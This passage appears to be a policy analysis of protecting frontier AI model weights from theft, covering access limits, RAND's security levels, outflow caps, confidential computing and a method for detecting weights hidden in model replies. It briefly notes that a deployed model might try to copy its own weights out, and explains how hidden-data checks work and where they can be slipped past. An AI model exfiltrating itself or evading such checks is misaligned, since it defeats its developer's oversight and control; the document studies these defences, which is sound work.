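The simplest defence is to give fewer people access. In a hypothetical example, each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of trying to steal the weights. If a second person must approve each use, and approvers wrongly allow one in five improper requests, each person's yearly chance of succeeding falls to 0.02%.

| People with access | Chance of at least one theft a year, no approval needed | With a second person's approval |
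|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 18% |
| 200 | 18% | 4% |
| 50 | 5% | 1% |

Cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 lowers the risk more than requiring approval does, and the two measures work better together. Reducing access is less disruptive than it might seem, because few people need to read the weights. However, a researcher with an unusual experiment has to ask somebody else to run it, and some people will resent losing access they used to have.

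Two-person approval, which Anthropic already requires for access to weights, makes staff wait. If 50 people each make four requests a day and wait 15 minutes for each, they spend 50 hours a day waiting, or an eighth of their combined working time if they cannot do other work meanwhile. Pressure to avoid the wait encourages approvers to agree without looking, and the rule achieves nothing if they approve every request. A junior employee may also find it hard to refuse a manager, and two people recruited by the same government can approve each other's requests.

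Logging records who used a model and for what, so it can reveal misuse even when no file leaves the company. It works only if the company keeps the records and someone examines them. Anthropic did not notice for eleven months that part of its logging was off.

Monitoring staff closely also harms trust, because most of the people it flags will be innocent. Suppose two of a company's 2,000 employees are spies, and its monitoring flags 90% of spies and 2% of everyone else. It will flag about 40 innocent people and probably both spies. The company will lose good staff if it treats all 42 as suspects, but it may miss the spies if it ignores most of the alerts.

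Vetting applicants slows hiring and can exclude people the company needs. Rejecting every Chinese national, for example, would turn away many honest engineers and would not stop an American who stole for money. Vetting also covers mainly an applicant's past. Ding began stealing three years after Google hired him, so even a perfect background check might have found nothing. Companies therefore need to watch for changes after people join, which raises the problem of trust again.

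Compartments limit what each employee can learn. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI says it kept the weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere. The store's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. An assistant that can read every document gives each employee the same access, so a company has to restrict the assistant as well.

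Separating teams makes it harder for staff to borrow code from another team or notice its mistakes. Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Even so, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, according to a person familiar with the matter.

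DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access after Alfozan's arrest. *Closing the AI Security Gap* adds that companies should ask staff which controls they could accept before imposing them, and offer counselling, ethics advisers and flexible working. This is partly a security measure, because an employee who can raise a concern with someone trustworthy has less reason to take it public by leaking a model.

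### Which insider dangers survive a stall

Today a frontier developer needs many skilled people, any of whom can object, resign or talk to a regulator. If models did the research, a few executives or engineers might direct the equivalent of thousands of researchers without needing their colleagues' consent. They could secretly train a model to obey them, or keep a breakthrough for themselves. The people best placed to do this might also control everyone else's access, so the approval rules would have to apply to the chief executive too.

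A stall removes the most extreme version of this danger, in which a small group quickly gains a lead that nobody can overtake, but some danger might remain. Models could replace most of the staff even if a chip shortage kept research from speeding up. The company would then have fewer people able to notice an abuse.

Insiders could still sell model weights, leak them or be coerced into handing them over if research automation stalls. A stall may lower the price a buyer would pay for a stolen model, but criminals and spy agencies could still use it. An employee whose relatives were in danger could still give in to threats. Someone who published a model out of conviction would do the same harm whether or not the model could improve its successor.

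The draft SL5 standard also treats models as possible insiders, because a model used inside a company has access to the company's systems and might try to copy its own weights out. That danger could persist even if AI research automation stalls, since a model does not need to speed up research to misuse the access its developer has given it.

If AI took over more of the research, a company might need few people with access to the weights and could restrict access without slowing research much. If automation stalled and humans kept doing the research, many people would still need access, and every restriction would slow them down. Insider theft would then be less valuable to a rival but no easier to prevent.

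## What the strongest security costs and what cheaper measures achieve

A company can use mostly rules and software to restrict which employees can access its weights. To get from SL3 to SL4 and SL5, it also has to change its buildings, its chips and how it serves customers. Some of these changes are fairly cheap, but the rest are most burdensome in a stall, when the company still depends on human researchers and paying customers.

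### What SL4 and SL5 require

At SL3, RAND recommends that a company keep its weights in a few central places, on machines it doesn't share with anyone, and let staff use them only through software that makes copying hard. As a rough guide, 100 people could run their own code on the weights, with limits on its output, 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 could make copies.

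SL4 requires the weights to be kept in a physically separate system, which may be one server or a whole data centre. Hardware limits how fast data can leave it, and every request passes through simple devices that cannot run an intruder's code. Changes to the software that handles those requests must wait at least 24 hours, so someone who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. The security team has about 100 people, at least ten of whom have experience of state hackers, and it can veto product decisions. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these requirements.

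RAND also recommends independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It calls for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because states know of many undisclosed software flaws. If an attacker had a 50% chance of defeating any one layer, the chance of defeating all of them would be 25% with two layers, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. Real layers share staff and suppliers, so the true chances would fall more slowly.

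The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets out a design for the top security level. It adds requirements to an existing US government catalogue of security controls, in ten families from access control to supply chains. Under this design, the company does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The weights sit in "weight enclaves" on that network, where only tested and signed code may run and nobody may write and run code interactively. Elsewhere on the network, researchers can try out new code more freely, including from offices in cities such as San Francisco. Two encryption devices from different suppliers protect each link between sites.

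Every room with access to the network needs a pair of interlocking doors. Phones and other wireless devices stay outside, and at least two fully vetted people must be present at all times. The company must also quarantine outside data, because an attacker could plant text or code that corrupts a model trained on it. Thiergart and colleagues accept that nobody can yet reliably detect such material when it is prepared by a skilled attacker.

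### What has changed since 2024

RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible still seems right, although companies now have a draft design and a target of 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable chips will be available in time or how much data an enclave should be allowed to send out.

SL4 is closer than SL5. Thiergart thinks only SL5 requires the whole industry and the government to work together, which implies that a determined company could reach SL4 largely by itself. But progress has been slow. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work. Nineteen months later, security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. At that pace, reaching SL5 by 2029 looks optimistic.

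### Money, research time and customers

RAND describes its security levels by staff, equipment and procedures rather than dollars, so any total cost is guesswork, but its staffing figures allow a partial estimate. At SL3, the security team should have at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. A company with 5,000 employees would need 250 security staff, already more than the 100 specified for SL4. At an assumed $500,000 each, they would cost $125 million a year. So for a large developer, most of the extra spending for SL4 would go to separate facilities and special hardware.

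Investigating a possible break-in is expensive too. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, an analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, says the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain an attack. At $4 per chip per hour, switching off a site with 100,000 chips would cost $9.6 million a day, so managers would be tempted to keep it running if the evidence of an intruder were weak. FAI adds that the usual ways of monitoring a company network may not work at all with the volumes of data that AI systems move.

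The published evidence on how security slows research is expert opinion, and the experts disagree. Some experts RAND consulted insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart warned that the strict compartments of American classified programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. The enclaves partly address this concern by confining the strictest rules to work that needs the weights.

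They create a new difficulty for training, though. Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and the company may not network enclaves together. Data above the outflow limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Chips that train a model together normally exchange updates constantly, so a developer that spreads a training run over several data centres would have to redesign the process or build one larger site. Thiergart and colleagues mention exchanging updates once a day on disks as a speculative possibility.

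The limits on serving customers may cost the most. Because the SL5 network has no outside connections, a model inside it cannot answer requests over the internet. RAND proposed running commercial models inside tamper-resistant devices like those that might support international agreements, but it knew of no working version in 2024, and in 2026 Gekker and colleagues still listed one as something to build. Until someone builds one, a company that puts its best model under SL5 has to sell weaker ones. If the company earned $20 billion a year and lost 30% of that to competitors with better products, it would lose $6 billion a year, 48 times the cost of the 250 security staff.

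### How long a theft takes under an outflow limit

Limiting how fast data can leave is one of the simplest protections, because it works even if nobody notices the intruder. The calculation is:

time needed for the theft = amount of data the thief needs ÷ permitted outflow

A model the size of Kimi K3 fills about 1,400 gigabytes at four bits per weight. RAND advises defenders to assume four-bit storage even if their own copy is larger, because a thief can compress the weights to that size and still have a good model. It also advises them to assume that stealing a tenth of the file or less might be enough, since part of a model may be useful and thieves may find better ways to compress the weights. The table applies RAND's example limits to this model.

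| Limit | Permitted outflow | Time to take the whole file | Time if a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, on a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day | 1,000 gigabytes a day | 1.4 days | 3.4 hours |
| SL4: 5% of the weights a year | 70 gigabytes a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5, isolated network: 50 gigabytes a month | 600 gigabytes a year | 28 months | 12 weeks |

At SL4 data flows out continuously over a cable, while at SL5 it leaves rarely, on disks that each hold no more than 1% of the weights, and several people must approve each disk. A thief would have to get at least 100 disks past them to take the whole file, even though the SL5 limit looks looser than the SL4 limit for a model of this size. RAND offered these numbers only as examples, and its experts argued heatedly about the method. Some thought it extremely useful and almost free, while others thought it would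 fail to stop thieves and badly disrupt legitimate work.

Both groups could be right, because the cost depends on what the company does with the model. A researcher who asks an unreleased model for test results needs far less output than a commercial service does. At about four bytes of text per token, 70 gigabytes is 17.5 billion tokens, which would sell for about $260,000 at Moonshot's price of $15 per million. Compression might increase that several times over, but a company with billions of dollars in sales would still need hundreds or thousands of separate copies, each with its own limit. A thief who controlled 1,000 of them could take a different thousandth of the file from each and finish in about a week instead of 20 years.

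Strict outflow limits therefore suit models that a company uses only internally. For a model with many customers, the company also needs to know whether the model's outgoing text contains anything besides answers.

### Checking that answers hide no weights

A thief who controls the computers that run a model could hide the weights in its ordinary replies. For example, where "big" and "large" would work equally well, choosing "big" can signal a 0 and choosing "large" a 1. An accomplice who uses the model as a customer then decodes the replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) introduces a way to detect this.

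Their method exploits the way a language model chooses words. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program then draws one at random. The randomness comes from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the same model, request and seed can repeat the draw and should nearly always get the same token. A thief who substitutes other tokens to carry a message breaks the match. The check has four steps:

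1. The company records each request, its answer and the seed.
2. A separate, trusted computer picks some of these records at random and runs them again.
3. It estimates how likely each token in the original answer was, given the seed, and flags those that are too unlikely.
4. Security staff investigate large discrepancies.

The third step is the hard one because reruns differ slightly even when nobody has tampered with the output. Chips add numbers in varying orders, and the rounding errors occasionally change which token the model chooses. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much of this variation is normal. A thief can still hide data within that normal variation, but only slowly.

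In a test on a model with about 30 billion weights, the check cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5%, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The check should take little extra computing. A computer can process a finished answer all at once, typically three to ten times faster than it could write one. If a company reran 10% of its traffic at five times the normal speed, it would need roughly 2% more computing. Checking a sample would still catch a careless thief. If every answer with hidden data would fail the check, a thief who sent 44 of them would have about a 1% chance (0.9⁴⁴) that none was in the 10% sample.

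This result could be weaker in practice. The largest model tested had about a hundredth as many weights as Kimi K3. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the thief has no other way to get the weights out, cannot tamper with the records or the checking computer, and cannot predict which answers the company will check. They put the false alarm rate below 1% in the abstract and at 0.01% in their list of contributions. A million checks could therefore produce up to 10,000 false alarms or about 100, and a security team could comfortably handle only 100.

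Even so, 200 days is a useful delay. If today's trend continues, a stolen model might keep its value for about six months, so a thief who needed the whole file would finish after rivals had caught up. But if a tenth of the file were enough, the theft would take only 20 days. This is one reason to combine the check with outflow limits wherever customers' needs allow.

### Weights that stay encrypted

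Companies already encrypt stored weights, and confidential computing would keep them encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip that runs the model. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip uses to prove that it is genuine and runs approved software. The company sends the encrypted weights only after the chip has proved this. The chip decrypts them internally and encrypts any sensitive data before sending it out, so a hacker who controls the surrounding computer sees only encrypted data.

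RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, and the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth in importance among all AI security priorities. It would protect copies in many data centres at once without stopping a company from serving customers. Brundage complained that it lacked the capacity to handle commercial models, a problem that better chips can fix.

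RAND reported in 2024 that commercial AI chips lacked protection against physical attack, and they still do. Thiergart and colleagues add that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for part of their security. These weaknesses matter most against states, which can send someone into a data centre or tamper with equipment on its way there.

A thief might also combine permitted operations into a forbidden one. A program that reads a single weight looks harmless, but running it trillions of times copies the whole model. The chip could refuse any sequence of operations that the company has not approved, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Or the company could merge many small operations into larger ones and check that those leak nothing. That would not require the chipmaker's help, but it would be more work for the company's engineers.

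Some security improvements need no new technology. Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank priorities by cost-effectiveness. The top three were a shared library of security guidance, common specifications for realistic test attacks, and plans for responding to incidents. Several of the authors work for a company that sells test attacks, a conflict of interest they disclose, and their colleagues helped design the interviews. The ranking is still plausible, because a company can write an incident plan in weeks but may wait years for a new chip.

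### What each step adds against each thief

The table shows what each step might buy, using invented chances that an attempt succeeds within a year.

| Thief | At SL3 | At SL4 | At SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 4% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Insider acting alone | 3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| State, standard operation | 30% | 5% | 3% |
| State, top-priority operation | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Criminals and lone insiders are a small risk after SL3, so the higher levels matter mostly against states.

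Suppose a state tries to steal the weights every year during a stall, a successful theft would do $10 billion of harm, and there is a 5% chance that the state makes the theft a top priority. Moving from SL3 to SL4 would then prevent about $2.5 billion of expected harm a year, nearly all of it from standard operations. Moving from SL4 to SL5 would prevent only about $340 million more, far less than the $6 billion in lost sales in the earlier example.

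If automated research took off, the harm might be $200 billion and the chance of a top-priority operation might be 50%. SL5 would then prevent about $32 billion more harm a year than SL4. These figures are guesses, but it follows from the definitions that SL5 adds less in a stall, because it is meant to stop operations that a state would then have less reason to mount.

### Whether any system could hold

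The 20% in the last row may be far too optimistic. A model in daily use runs on thousands of chips that people install, repair and replace, and every copy of the weights gives an attacker another chance to steal them. SL5 addresses operations with budgets of up to $1 billion. RAND reports that undisclosed software flaws sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, so $1 billion could buy 400 of the most expensive. RAND also cites a median of five years before an outsider discovers the same flaw. A state can also bribe or threaten staff, which is why some of RAND's experts thought that no system could seriously hinder it.

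A company that finds complete isolation too inconvenient may also adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. The draft standard allows a company's own security chief, who would be easier to persuade than an outside inspector, to certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list how much assurance this gives as an open question.

Even good protection fails eventually if the attacker keeps trying. A state with a 10% chance of success each year has a 41% chance of stealing the weights at least once in five years.

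But a company doesn't need to protect any one model for five years if rivals will match it in six months. At the same rate, the chance of losing a particular model in those six months is about 5%, and a thief who steals it halfway through gets only three months' use of the lead. Thiergart replies to the pessimists that companies can at least make attacks much more expensive, so a spy agency could afford fewer of them.

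Delay also makes detection more likely. If staff have a 2% chance of noticing a leak on any given day, they will probably miss a theft that takes one day, but they have a 98% chance of catching one that takes 200 days, and they can stop it before the thief has the whole file. If they discover the theft too late to stop it, they can still warn software makers to look for the flaws that the stolen model could find, and the government can consider how to respond. RAND suggests planting fake copies of the weights that set off an alarm when anyone opens them, although many of its experts doubted that this works.

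This reply is weaker when a single theft does lasting harm, as it could with a model that finds weaknesses in encryption or helps people make biological weapons. A company would need to keep the chance of theft low for as long as such a model remained dangerous, not just delay theft briefly.

### How a stall changes the sum

A stall would give chipmakers time to finish security features that take years to develop, and a company could include shielding in its next data centre instead of rebuilding an existing one. If equipment also went out of date more slowly, the annual cost would fall. A $2 billion facility costs $400 million a year if it lasts five years and $200 million if it lasts ten.

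Security that slows research also takes away less of a company's lead if the whole industry has slowed down. If a company has a 12-point lead and both it and its rivals gain 2 points a month, a measure that makes its research 10% slower reduces the lead by 2.4 points in a year, or a fifth. If the whole industry's pace halves, the same measure reduces the lead by 1.2 points. But if only the company slows, its lead is already shrinking, and its managers will resist anything that shrinks it faster.

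Other effects of a stall push the cost up. Customers may stop paying extra for new models barely better than the old ones, and the company would then have less to spend on security and be less able to afford turning customers away. A stolen model may also stay useful for a year instead of six months. If so, a check that delays the thief by 200 days would leave more than five months to use the model, instead of none.

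The extra time helps only if someone uses it. Chipmakers will not add expensive protections that few customers want, and a developer under pressure from investors may postpone a project that mainly benefits people outside the company. Public money could make up for some of the lost urgency. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked joint investment by governments and AI companies sixth in importance, because it could pay for security that no organisation could achieve alone.
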